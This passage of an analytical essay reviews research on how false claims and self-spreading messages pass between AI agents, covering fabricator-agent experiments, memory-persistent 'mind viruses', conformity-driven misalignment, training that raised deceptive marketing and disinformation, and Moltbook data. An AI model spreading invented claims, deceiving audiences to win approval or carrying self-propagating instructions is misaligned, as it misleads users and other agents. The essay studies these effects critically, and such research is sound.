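
Even successful checking does not eliminate false claims if copying keeps producing new ones. Suppose agents catch half the false claims at each step, but 5% of true claims become false in retelling and are not checked until the next step. With s = 1.7, false claims settle at a third of the total.

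### Many copies of one model

Agents could be much better than people at checking claims. They can search for evidence or rerun a calculation in seconds, and an operator can require them to check every time.

But the simple model assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching an error. If every agent is a copy of the same language model, a false claim that fools one of them may fool them all. Suppose the language model always recognizes half of all false claims and never recognizes the other half. The first check removes half the false claims, as in the last row of the table, but later checks remove none. After ten steps, the ratio of false claims to true ones is about 100 times its starting value (0.5 × 1.7¹⁰), instead of a fifth of it.

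This is an extreme case, since copies with different instructions or evidence won't always agree. Shared knowledge also helps, because the first agent will reject a claim that every copy recognizes as false. Using different models, or giving agents different sources of evidence, would make the agents less likely to make the same mistakes.

Checking a claim can also become less reliable as the claim spreads. Yu and colleagues found that models accepted under 10% of invented claims when asked alone, but at least a third after interacting in networks where agents could publish supporting articles for others to find. An agent that searches for confirmation may find only what other agents have written.

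Suppose agents catch half of false claims when those are very rare, and the catch rate c falls as they become more common, so that c = 0.5 × (1 − x), where x is the proportion of claims that are false. With s = 1.7, x shrinks if it is below about 18% and grows if it is above that. False claims could then end up rare in one network and common in another with identical agents, because the second started with more of them.

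Conformity could produce a similar tipping point if agents defer to whatever most others say. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which conformity drove populations of individually aligned agents into stable misaligned states.

### Limited attention and a retracted result

An agent can't check or compare messages it never reads. *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information* (Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues, 2017) presented a well-known model that seemed to show that limited attention was enough to make poor information spread as well as good, even when everyone prefers the good. The model simulated a network of 1,000 users, each linked to about 20 others. Every meme had a quality between 0 and 1, which could stand for originality, beauty or truthfulness.

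At each step, the simulation picked one user at random. With probability μ, the user posted a new meme. Otherwise, the user reshared one of the latest α messages in their feed, chosen with probability proportional to its quality. A higher μ means more new memes compete for attention, and a higher α means users look at more of the messages in their feed.

For example, if a feed contains one message of quality 0.9 and one of quality 0.3, the user picks the better one 75% of the time. If the feed contains four copies of the worse message, that chance falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.3), or 43%. A poor message that gets an early lead can therefore spread more than a better one.

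Qiu and colleagues measured how well the network selected for quality with Kendall's τ, a correlation between the ranking of memes by quality and their ranking by popularity. It's 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they're unrelated. Selection for quality got weaker as μ rose or α fell. They then estimated μ from a million Twitter users, whose average was about 0.75, and α from about ten million scrolling sessions on Tumblr, where users stopped at an average of 14 posts. When they let both values vary between users as they did in the data, τ was only about 0.17 in the corrected version of the paper. Ignoring ties, the better of two memes is then the more popular one about 58% of the time.

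The published paper went further and concluded that low-quality memes were just as likely to go viral as high-quality ones. Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that dozens of news outlets covered it. The researchers later found errors when they tried to reproduce their own results. They alerted the journal, which took almost a year to decide between a correction and a retraction, according to a news report that Gelman quotes in *Widely cited study of fake news retracted by researchers*. The paper was retracted on 7 January 2019.

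Vice reported, citing the retraction notice, that a software bug had produced an incorrect value and that the researchers had used "erroneous data" in their modelling. Cosmos' *Fake news journal paper revealed as fake news* reports that, with the right data, high-quality memes spread far more often and more broadly than low-quality ones. According to the notice, the claim of equal virality "is not supported".

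The more modest finding still holds. According to the editor's note to Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*, people are more likely to share low-quality information the more information overwhelms them. Filippo Menczer, one of the researchers, told Lee that finite attention is an important factor but doesn't seem sufficient by itself to explain why misinformation goes viral.

The paper had also compared the model with Facebook shares of 1,125 real articles. Articles that supported false claims or undermined true ones were about as likely to go viral as those that did the opposite. The corrected model doesn't reproduce this, so some other factor, such as bots or more exciting content, must have helped the false claims.

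In this model, overload weakens the advantage of better messages but doesn't turn it into a disadvantage. Overload might affect agents less than people because agents can read long feeds quickly. Selection for quality was strongest when users read at least 50 messages and no more than half of all posts were new. But agents can also write new messages with very little effort, and a large number of them would increase overload and weaken selection for quality.

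### Rewards from outside the network

People rarely face consequences for sharing a false story about a distant event, but many agents do work that exposes some of their errors. If an agent believes a false claim about how software behaves, its code may fail a test, and the agent or its user may then correct the claim. If such feedback makes true claims r times as likely to survive each step as false ones, it divides the factor in the checking model by r. At s = 1.7 and c = 0.3, the factor is 1.19, so an r of 1.2 would stop false claims from gaining.

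This protection covers only claims that affect a task soon enough for someone to notice. A false claim about a historical event might never cause a failure. An agent could also succeed despite a false belief and then treat the success as evidence for that belief.

Some outside rewards favour false claims. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in China in which paid services published many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist. Several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. The people who run such campaigns make money if agents repeat the claim, so they have a reason to keep rewriting it until agents do.

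Developers choose some of the rewards through training. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that selection among written memories during deployment should be weaker and more benign than selection during training. If training hasn't produced power-seeking values, they think deployment is very unlikely to. They concede that this argument is less convincing if developers work hard against the problem in training and ignore it afterwards. The argument also applies poorly to factual claims, since training can't prepare a model for every false report about later events.

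Instructions can change an agent's behaviour more directly than a reminder changes a person's. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, while in experiments by Yu and colleagues, a general reminder to judge the evidence helped only a little. This may be because an agent can recognize a request to copy a message from the text alone, but usually needs outside evidence to recognize a false claim. Instructions can also have the opposite effect, because an operator can tell agents to promote a claim whether or not it's true.

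## Controlled tests of what language models pass on

Researchers can directly test some premises about which messages spread among AI agents, because they can show a language model the same message thousands of times and change one detail at a time. They have studied how models retell stories, reshare posts, respond to false claims and write for an audience. What these experiments show about accuracy depends on who chose the agents' goal and whether the researchers measured how accurate the messages were. For example, if researchers tell agents to seek attention, the results can't show that agents would seek it without being told.

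### Models standing in for people

Many studies use language models to simulate people. A researcher might instruct a model to answer as a 60-year-old teacher who distrusts science, then treat the answer as a prediction of what such a teacher would do. Other studies examine what the models themselves do when they exchange messages. A result that counts as a failure in the first kind of study can be useful in the second. If real teachers share a false claim 10% of the time and the model playing them shares it 60% of the time, the model is a poor stand-in for teachers, but anyone who runs agents on that model needs to know about the 60% rate.

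*Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) compared language models' answers with those of 1,571 people who had taken part in three surveys. The respondents had rated false claims, such as one that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, for accuracy and for how willing they would be to share them. The researchers gave a range of models a profile of each respondent's demographics, attitudes, media habits and the people they talked to, then had the models answer the same questions as that respondent.

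| Survey | Correlation between belief and sharing: people | Models | Variation in belief explained by profile: people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, US (486 people) | 0.61 | 0.93 | 7% | 83% |
| Climate change, US (377) | 0.42 | 0.96 | 10% | 76% |
| Pandemic politics, South Korea (708) | 0.34 | 0.75 | 23% | 74% |

The models' willingness to share a claim followed their belief in it very closely. People's sharing follows their beliefs less closely, as the experiments by Pennycook and colleagues also showed. A simulation that used these models in place of people would therefore exaggerate how much correcting a belief reduces sharing.

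The models also made little use of the information about a respondent's social circle. When Choi and colleagues left this information out of their statistical analysis, they could predict the simulated answers almost as well as before, but not the real ones. This is a serious weakness in a tool for studying how claims pass between people.

Part of the gap in the table may arise because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of several models before calculating these figures. Averaging removes the random variation in each model's answers, which tends to strengthen correlations, whereas a survey respondent answers only once. Averaging is less likely to explain why the models neglect social circles.

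Agents that stand in for people can also be too alike. In *LLMs are Introvert*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people and 200 agents the same awkward situations, such as finding out that a close friend had held a party without inviting them. People's judgements of how to respond covered most of the scale, while the agents' answers clustered in the low to moderate range. A population of such agents would have few of the furious or reckless members who might start a cascade among people.

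### When the instructions produce the result

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers, proposes six conditions for treating a simulation as evidence about people. Agents should have varied backgrounds, respond to one another rather than to statistics supplied by the researcher, and remember earlier rounds. Their instructions shouldn't ask for the behaviour under study, the model shouldn't be able to recognize the experiment, and researchers should compare the results with data on real people. About 91% of the simulations clearly failed at least one condition, and only 2.4% met all six.

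Six recent models correctly guessed the purpose of a simulation from its instructions 65% of the time. A model that recognizes a famous experiment may reproduce the textbook result. The same models judged that about half of the instructions steered agents towards the expected behaviour. That figure is rougher, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges. The models often counted an assigned personality as steering, and the human judges did not.

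The audit's rerun of a fake-news simulation shows that a single instruction can greatly change how many agents believe a false story. In the original study, two agents started with the story, and agents then talked to randomly chosen peers and decided whether to believe it. They were instructed to show confirmation bias, meaning that they should more readily believe whatever fitted their existing views. On average, 56% of agents ended up believing the story with that instruction, and 33% without it.

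Agents with the instruction also repeated it as a reason for believing the story, while those without it often mentioned the need for independent verification. In nearly every simulation without the instruction, all the agents came to disbelieve false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator, within five rounds.

The six conditions don't apply to studies of how a particular group of machines behaves. An operator may well run a thousand identical agents with no memory, and it's useful to know what they would do. But the wording of the instructions still limits what the results mean. The 56% comes from agents told to be biased, and the 33% is closer to what these agents would do without that instruction.

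### Retelling a story

In a transmission chain, each participant retells what the previous one produced. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran such chains with an early version of ChatGPT in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023). They used stories from five earlier lines of research on people and found that the model favoured much the same content as people had. It tended to keep negative, threatening and social details, and details that fitted gender stereotypes or violated expectations about biology.

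This supports the idea that a language model can learn human preferences from text without having human feelings. Acerbi and Stubbersfield told the model to retell stories but didn't specify which details to keep. However, they measured which details survived, not whether those details were true, and a negative detail can be the most important fact in an accurate report. The experiments also used only one model, which is now several generations old.

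Later studies have measured how much of the original message survives. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran a game of telephone in which 15 agents passed a message along a line. The original instructions told agents to be as accurate as possible. Without this instruction, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster.

They also report that these agents did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = .079). The estimated difference between those two groups was about four times the difference made by removing the request for accuracy (0.044 against 0.011), but the estimate was much less precise. The result therefore does not show that agents without instructions are as unfaithful as agents trying to distort the message.

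Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, tested longer chains on GPT-4o, with 30 rewrites of each of ten short news articles. They wrote 21 personas for the model, including a young parent, a conservative religious leader, a medical expert and a politically neutral news agency. After each rewrite, an automated auditor tried to use the new version to answer ten factual questions about the original article. The misinformation index was the number it could no longer answer correctly.

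In chains where the same persona did all 30 rewrites, the young parent lost an average of 5.5 of the ten facts, while neutral news agencies, investigative journalists and medical experts lost fewer than two. Maurya and colleagues classed an average loss of more than three facts as "propaganda", and 85% of the chains with randomly mixed personas met that definition, compared with 31% of single-persona chains.

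The labels are misleading because the index counts an omission the same as a falsehood. An accurate one-sentence summary of an article might answer only two of the ten questions, which would give it a score of eight, well within the "propaganda" range. The index measures how far a new version departs from the article, so a high score doesn't show that the version asserts anything false.

Maurya and colleagues also chose the slant. For the left-wing persona, for example, they told the model to prioritize social justice and highlight economic inequality. An article could be expected to change after 30 rewrites under those instructions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o is more likely to pass on slanted news than other news.

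Simple loss could explain why mixed chains did worse. Suppose two-thirds of the personas preserve every fact they receive and the rest preserve 80%. A mixed chain of 30 would include about ten of the careless personas, leaving 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the original facts. The careful personas couldn't restore the others, because each saw only the previous version. (In a few of the real chains, the index fell from as high as five back to one or zero. A lost fact shouldn't be able to return, so either the model guessed it from the context or the auditor was inconsistent.)

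The agents in these chains copied the article under instructions and had no choice about whether to pass it on. How accurately an agent copies seems to depend on its role, since the same model kept most of the facts when it wrote as a medical expert or a journalist.

### Resharing a post

Resharing involves no rewriting, so it isolates the decision to pass a message on. Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied this decision in networks of 1,000 agents, all built on the small open model Mistral 7B, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. The instructions described each agent as a social media user who "tries to maximize engagement". Each agent saw a one-sentence political post and how many of the accounts it followed supported it, then answered yes or no when asked whether to reshare the post.

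Of the four posts, two called for stopping or limiting migration, one was about defunding the police, and one said that everybody should have the right to own a gun. Each cascade began when a few randomly chosen agents, called seeds, shared the post. An agent decided whether to share it each time one of its contacts did, with no memory of its earlier decisions. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

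To predict the cascades, Baumann and Starnini measured the response function f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post at a single exposure when m of its k contacts have already shared it. They estimated it by querying the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, or about two million times per post.

When one of an agent's three contacts had shared, the agent passed on the gun-rights post with probability f(1, 3) = 0.82. For each of the other posts the probability was at most 0.23. To see why this difference matters, imagine a network in which every agent has exactly three contacts. An agent that gets the post from one contact and shares it exposes the other two, so early in the cascade the reproduction number is

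R = 2 × f(1, 3).

For the gun-rights post, R is 1.64 and the cascade tends to grow. For the other posts, R is at most 0.46, so a few seeds won't set off a large cascade. The sparsest real network, where agents averaged two contacts, was harder to spread through, but the gun-rights post was still the only one to take off suddenly. Its cascade jumped to about 73% of the network once about 1.6% of agents were seeds.

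#### From single answers to cascades

An agent that says no can still say yes later, when more of its contacts have shared the post. By the time m contacts have shared, the probability that the agent has shared is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

Suppose an agent has three contacts, and its probability of sharing a message is 0.23 after one of them has shared it and 0.6 after two have. Once two have shared, the probability that the agent has too is 1 − 0.77 × 0.4, or about 69%. This is higher than 60% because the agent could also have shared after the first contact did.

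The next step is to find q, the probability that any given contact of an agent will share. It starts at the proportion of agents that are seeds. We use q to calculate how many of an agent's contacts are likely to have shared, and F then gives the probability that the agent shares too. Since every agent is also somebody's contact, this produces a new, higher value of q. Repeating the calculation until q stops rising gives the final size of the cascade. Sometimes q settles close to its starting value and the post barely spreads, but with slightly more seeds, q may keep rising until most of the network has shared.

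The predictions closely matched the full simulations. This was expected, because the probability of each agent's answer depended only on the post, m and k, and f recorded that probability for every combination. The police post spread slightly earlier than predicted, which Baumann and Starnini report as a limitation but don't explain.

#### More contacts, lower thresholds

The value of f depends on the number of contacts as well as the fraction that have shared. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, it shared with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The table gives the point at which the probability of sharing reached 0.5 across the four posts.

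| Contacts | Fraction that must have shared | Number that must have shared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28% to 34% | 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | 9 to 15 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | 12 to 18 |

When Baumann and Starnini replaced f with its average over agents with different numbers of contacts, their predictions of cascade size on networks with a few very well-connected agents were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, depending on the post. On the sparsest network, the averaged f failed to predict the large gun-rights cascade at all, because it put the chance of sharing at 0.45 instead of 0.82 when a third of an agent's contacts had shared.

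A message's transmissibility among agents can vary with how many contacts they have. The gun-rights post was far more transmissible than the others among agents with few contacts, but about as transmissible as them among agents with many.

#### What the posts could not test

The experiment couldn't test accuracy because all four posts were opinions, which were neither true nor false. It does support the premise that agents pass on some messages more readily than others, since the model, instructions and network were the same for every post. But the researchers set engagement as the goal and asked each agent whether it supported the post. A yes could mean that the model expected the post to attract attention, agreed with it, or was following the crowd.

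Baumann and Starnini didn't test whether the gun-rights post kept its advantage when reworded. It was the only one of the four posts phrased as a right everybody should have, which models may be more likely to endorse than a demand to stop something.

The posts also never competed for the agents' attention, because each query showed only one. According to earlier research that Baumann and Starnini cite, Twitter users with many contacts are less likely to share any given message because more messages compete for their attention. An agent that had to choose one post from a feed of 50 might behave the same way.

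How agents learn what others think may matter too. *The PIMMUR Principles* reran an experiment in which a model was told how many others had chosen each answer to a question. When agents instead had to infer one another's opinions from discussion, they were less likely to switch to the majority's answer. Agents on a platform that displays share counts may therefore follow the crowd more than agents that only talk.

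The same method could fairly easily test the effect of accuracy. Researchers could measure f for a true claim and a false version of it, first with an instruction to maximize engagement and then with an instruction to inform readers.

### Accepting false claims

Yu and colleagues knew every claim in their experiment was false because they had invented all 540. Each was about something that doesn't exist, such as a seventh member of the South Korean group IVE. In the main tests, they instructed one agent, the fabricator, to promote the claim and five "honest" agents to assess it.

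The agents interacted for ten rounds after the fabricator published its first article. In each round, every agent searched a simulated web, read its contacts' latest messages, and declared whether it accepted the claim, rejected it or was uncertain. It then updated its private memory. An honest agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which other agents could find in the next round.

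The table shows the percentage of honest agents that accepted the claims. In the middle column, all six agents ran on the same model, and each could message all the others. The last column comes from a test with 100 of the claims, in which the fabricator always ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Model of the honest agents | Asked alone | After ten rounds, same model as fabricator | After ten rounds, small model as fabricator |
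|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |

Models asked alone could also answer "uncertain", so their low figures don't show that they knew the claims were false. Yu and colleagues had also removed claims that another small model accepted without evidence, which would tend to lower these figures.

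For Claude Opus 5, acceptance fell from 47% to 10% when a small model did the promoting, but for the Llama model it rose slightly. A more capable fabricator may write more convincing articles, or agents may be easily persuaded by text that resembles their own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the more capable models also sometimes refused to act as fabricators.

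#### One article read by everyone

Most agents got the claims from the search engine rather than from conversation. Yu and colleagues tested the channels separately with Qwen3-8B. Agents that could only search accepted 85.0% of the claims, compared with 27.5% for agents that could only talk. Agents with only memory accepted 6.6%, close to the rate for the model asked by itself. The 27.5% is near the 33% in the fake-news rerun, where agents could also only talk, though the models and claims may have differed too much for a close comparison.

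In a separate test without any interaction, Qwen3-8B accepted 88% of the claims when only one of the ten search results was a fabricated article. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing. This looks much more like a broadcast than a cascade, because every agent could read the fabricator's articles directly and the claim didn't need to pass from one honest agent to another. That may also be why the network's layout made little difference to how many agents finally accepted a claim.

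In the main tests, an honest agent had to publish a supporting article if it accepted the claim and could not publish one otherwise. The experiment therefore tests what agents believe more than what they choose to pass on. Outside the experiment, agents might accept a claim and never mention it, or pass it on while doubting it.

Accepting a new claim because an article supports it can be reasonable. For example, a band may well have added a member since the model's training ended, and the other pages in the simulated web didn't mention the subject. More worryingly, the four Qwen models accepted an average of 82% of claims that were impossible by definition or by physical law, compared with 98% of the most plausible ones. By subject, they accepted 98% of claims about commerce and 72% of claims about mathematics, which an agent could sometimes refute by reasoning alone.

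The experiment can't show whether agents favour false claims, because it included no true ones for comparison. Researchers would need to add true claims about events that happened after the models' training, and give every claim the same amount of supporting material.

#### Withdrawal and correction

Yu and colleagues also tested whether false beliefs last without the agent that promoted them. They removed the fabricator at round five but left its articles on the simulated web. By round ten, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both models. Keeping the fabricator active made a difference of at most 2.6 points. Agents could still find the old articles by searching, so the result shows that the beliefs lasted without active promotion, but not that they would last if the articles disappeared.

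They then compared four ways of reducing acceptance, using Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Honest agents accepting the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Label the original web pages as official | 83.4% |
| Remind agents to judge the evidence | 79.7% |
| Publish articles refuting the claim | 57.1% |
| Send every agent a correction | 27.8% |

The official label may have failed because the labelled pages contained nothing about the invented subject, so even an agent that trusted them would have found no evidence there against the claim. The two measures that worked gave agents specific evidence against it. A correction sent to every agent worked better than refutations that agents had to find among the search results, but it requires someone to know that the claim is false and be able to reach every agent. More than a quarter of the agents still accepted the claim after the correction.

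### Writing for an audience

The agents in these experiments received messages and repeated, reshared or judged them. Agents may also write messages to win approval, and training can reward them for it. In the 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained small open models to win over simulated audiences with sales pitches, political campaign messages, and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played members of the public and chose between competing messages. The training made the writers more likely to produce the kind of message that won.

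| Setting | Gain in approval after training | Change in false or misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative increases. A 188.6% rise nearly triples the rate, which could mean going from 1% to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%. The gains in approval were small by comparison, so the models lost a good deal of accuracy for a modest advantage, despite instructions to stay truthful.

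El and Zou set the goal through training and measured truthfulness separately, using another language model to look for false or misleading statements. Their experiment comes closer than the others to testing whether messages become less accurate as they become more successful with an audience. But it measures whether audience members like a message, not whether they pass it on.

Language models simulated the audience, so the results may not predict what human customers or voters would reward. This limitation matters less for networks of AI agents, where the readers are also language models. But an agent reading to complete a task may have different preferences from a model playing an ordinary voter.

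It's also unclear whether the audience or the training caused the increase in false statements. The audience may have preferred messages that contained them. For example, an invented figure can make a post sound better informed to a reader who can't check it. The audience may instead have cared only about confidence or vividness, and the model may have made more false statements as it learned to write more boldly. Or repeatedly training a model on its own messages may make it less careful about facts, regardless of which messages the audience prefers.

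Comparing the trained model with the original can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to train one copy on the winning messages and another on the same number of messages chosen at random. If both copies became equally inaccurate, the audience's preferences couldn't be the cause. If only the copy trained on winning messages became less accurate, researchers could repeat the training with an audience that is given the facts, to see whether it still rewards false claims.

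## What spread in networks of AI agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, is the largest public record of agents exchanging messages outside an experiment. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Researchers have analysed millions of its posts and comments, but these records show much more clearly what agents reacted to than what they passed on.

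### How agents post, reply and vote

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act by itself. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) inspected this software and found that an agent wakes every 30 minutes to four hours, downloads Moltbook's current instructions, browses the feed, and then replies, votes, comments or posts. The instructions tell agents to "upvote generously" and to prioritise engaging with other posts over writing new ones.

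The agent that Dube and colleagues examined received about 25,300 tokens (short units of text) of instructions, tool descriptions and notes about its character before it saw any posts, so a typical 200-token post made up less than 1% of what the model read. The software also discards posts at the end of each session unless the agent saves a note about them. An idea can last in an agent only if it gets into the agent's files, which is how the mind viruses built by Papadopoulos and colleagues persisted.

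### How far people steer the agents

A person can tell an agent what to post at any time. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

To estimate how many agents acted on their own, Li measured how regularly each one posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

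These percentages are rough. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts after a random half of its wake-ups scores about 0.71, which falls in the ambiguous range. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. A single interruption can also make a regular agent look erratic. An agent with thirty gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours scores about 1.4, and Moltbook's outage of about 44 hours around the start of February could have caused a gap of about that length.

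Li uses that shutdown to validate the method. Owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people returned first. But agents with regular timing made up 47.9% of those active from 3 to 6 February. Li's explanation is that they needed no manual reconfiguration, which conflicts with the explanation for the first six hours.

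Li also looked for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted news coverage, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None started with a clearly autonomous agent, but Li could classify the first poster's timing for only four of them. Since 15.3% of agents counted as autonomous, a random sample of four would include no autonomous agents about half the time. The shutdown provides better evidence of human involvement. Anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which is consistent with a few people having prompted their agents to write it.

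Another of the themes, agents writing about "my human", appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Moltbook's own instructions to agents contained the phrase, so it could have appeared across the network without any agent copying it from another.

### Why replies and votes are not reshares

A retweet shows the same message to a new audience. A reply stays in the thread and may disagree with the post. An upvote may raise a post in the feed so that more agents see it, but it doesn't create another copy. A post with 1,000 upvotes and 100 replies could therefore have a reproduction number of zero if no agent copied it.

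Votes also depend on the platform's instructions. Li found that posts on topics Moltbook had suggested averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other posts. Agents may have liked these posts more, or may have followed an instruction to welcome newcomers and discuss certain subjects.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, come closest to measuring cascades on Moltbook. They looked for phrases of two to five words that at least two agents had used, treated the earliest post with the phrase as the origin, and counted later uses as adoptions. This produced 10,323 cascades among 90,704 agents. Most were small and a few were huge, as on Twitter.

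However, the method would count two agents as a cascade if both wrote "my human" because they had read the same instructions. The cascades contain 8.6 million adoptions, about three for every interaction in the data, so the method must count many posts several times. It would also miss an agent that passed on a claim in different words.

Yee and Koh's results on repeated exposure are also hard to interpret. In one of their models, an agent becomes more likely to adopt a phrase with each exposure up to about the 22nd (calculated from the coefficients). In another, each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh take both results as evidence of diminishing returns, but the models imply opposite effects for a second exposure.

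### Templates and duplicates

Many identical posts come from the same script rather than from agents copying one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,044,201 posts and 3,156,286 comments, covering 148,335 agents from 27 January to 28 February. Of the posts, 57.2% were commands in a fixed format for creating or trading a crypto token. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these commands, which made up 96% of that day's posts.

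The number of token commands on Moltbook is little evidence of whether a typical agent that read one would have passed it on. If each command counted as a reshare, this would be the most transmissible message on the site. Yet when agents discussed the commands in communities devoted to other subjects, 34% of their posts were complaints.

Comments have the same problem. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February. Their comments on the same post typically appeared 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one operator ran all four. An average over all comments that week therefore partly reflects how these accounts were run.

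Papadopoulos and colleagues searched Moltbook for self-propagating posts and found about 2,000, by about 400 authors. Each cluster of similar posts came from one or a few agents, and there were few organic reposts. Even posts designed to spread seem to have depended mostly on their authors repeating them.

### Negative posts and their replies

The largest study of tone, *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), covers 2,894,804 posts and 1,479,965 comments from 27 January to 6 May 2026. A program labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive, and agreed with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 300. Negative posts received 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones.

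Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but templates may explain much of the difference. If half of all the posts were token commands that the program labelled neutral and that drew no comments, the remaining neutral posts would average about 1.14 comments, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3. The comparison also doesn't control for topic, author or date.

Ben Chaabane and colleagues conclude that agents neutralize negativity, because most replies to negative content were neutral. The table shows the tone of replies by the type of content they answered. The last row shows the expected tone of replies to negative content if the tone labels of all replies were shuffled at random.

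| Content answered | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Negative, with labels shuffled | 19.6% | 53.7% | 26.7% |

The table doesn't support their conclusion very well. Replies to negative content were neutral about as often as replies in general, so agents weren't responding to negativity with unusual calm. But those replies were negative about 10 percentage points more often than chance would produce, and positive about 10 points less often. That looks like mild contagion, although agents could also have reacted separately to the same bad news.

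Negativity still couldn't spread far within a thread, because most chains ended when nobody replied, whatever the tone of the last comment. A negative post drew an average of 1.54 comments, of which 29.7% were negative, or about 0.46 negative comments per post. Each comment drew only about 0.13 replies of any kind.

Among people, negative words increased clicks on Upworthy's headlines, and tweets with moral-emotional words were retweeted more. The extra comments on negative Moltbook posts are more like the clicks than the retweets, since neither clicking nor commenting passes a message on. Ben chaabane and colleagues relied on earlier research for how people behave and didn't analyse human replies, so their data can't show that agents calm a discussion more than people do.

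### Hostility within a thread

Feng and colleagues studied a narrower kind of negativity, open antagonism towards another agent, and used a language model to label it in Moltbook and Reddit content.

Hostile comments were more common after earlier hostility. On hostile posts, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. The subject of the thread could explain these differences, because a thread about token spam may provoke many agents independently.

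Hostility was about as common in Reddit posts as in Moltbook posts, but much more common in Reddit comments than in Moltbook comments. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, and the replies to the rest were mostly neutral. Training may make agents less quarrelsome than people, but agents also rarely reply to comments of any kind. Feng and colleagues report the effect of early hostility only for agents, so their results don't show whether hostility spreads more easily among people.

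Studies of specific emotions disagree too much to test whether high-arousal emotion helps messages spread among agents. Dube and colleagues reported that fear made up 40.3% of the non-neutral emotion in posts. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) analysed 232,000 posts from the first 12 days and found that fear was the main emotion in 0.11% of them, or about 0.4% of the non-neutral ones. Its program could choose from 28 categories, compared with seven for Dube and colleagues' program, and the samples differ somewhat, but a hundredfold difference suggests that the measured share of fear depends mostly on the program used.

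### Rewards and stated personas

Upvotes could affect what spreads if agents learn to write whatever gets upvoted. Feng and colleagues measured what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the most popular agents, which the researchers interpret as a response to reward, and about 35% for agents of middling popularity.

Some of this pattern would appear even if agents did not respond to reward. If an agent has three posts and each is equally likely to be its most upvoted, on average a third of its posts will come after that one. With many posts, the expected share approaches half. The 35% may therefore only reflect less popular agents posting a few times. The 60% is above what chance would produce, but the number of active agents peaked on 31 January, so early posts may have had more voters. Agents that kept posting also had more time to become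 popular.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with the descriptions of their personas. Among 9,214 agents, average similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents moved away from their persona. The study had no control group of agents that hadn't been rewarded, and similarity also declined over agents' first week in general. An agent that started issuing token commands would drift from its persona whether or not anyone had upvoted it.

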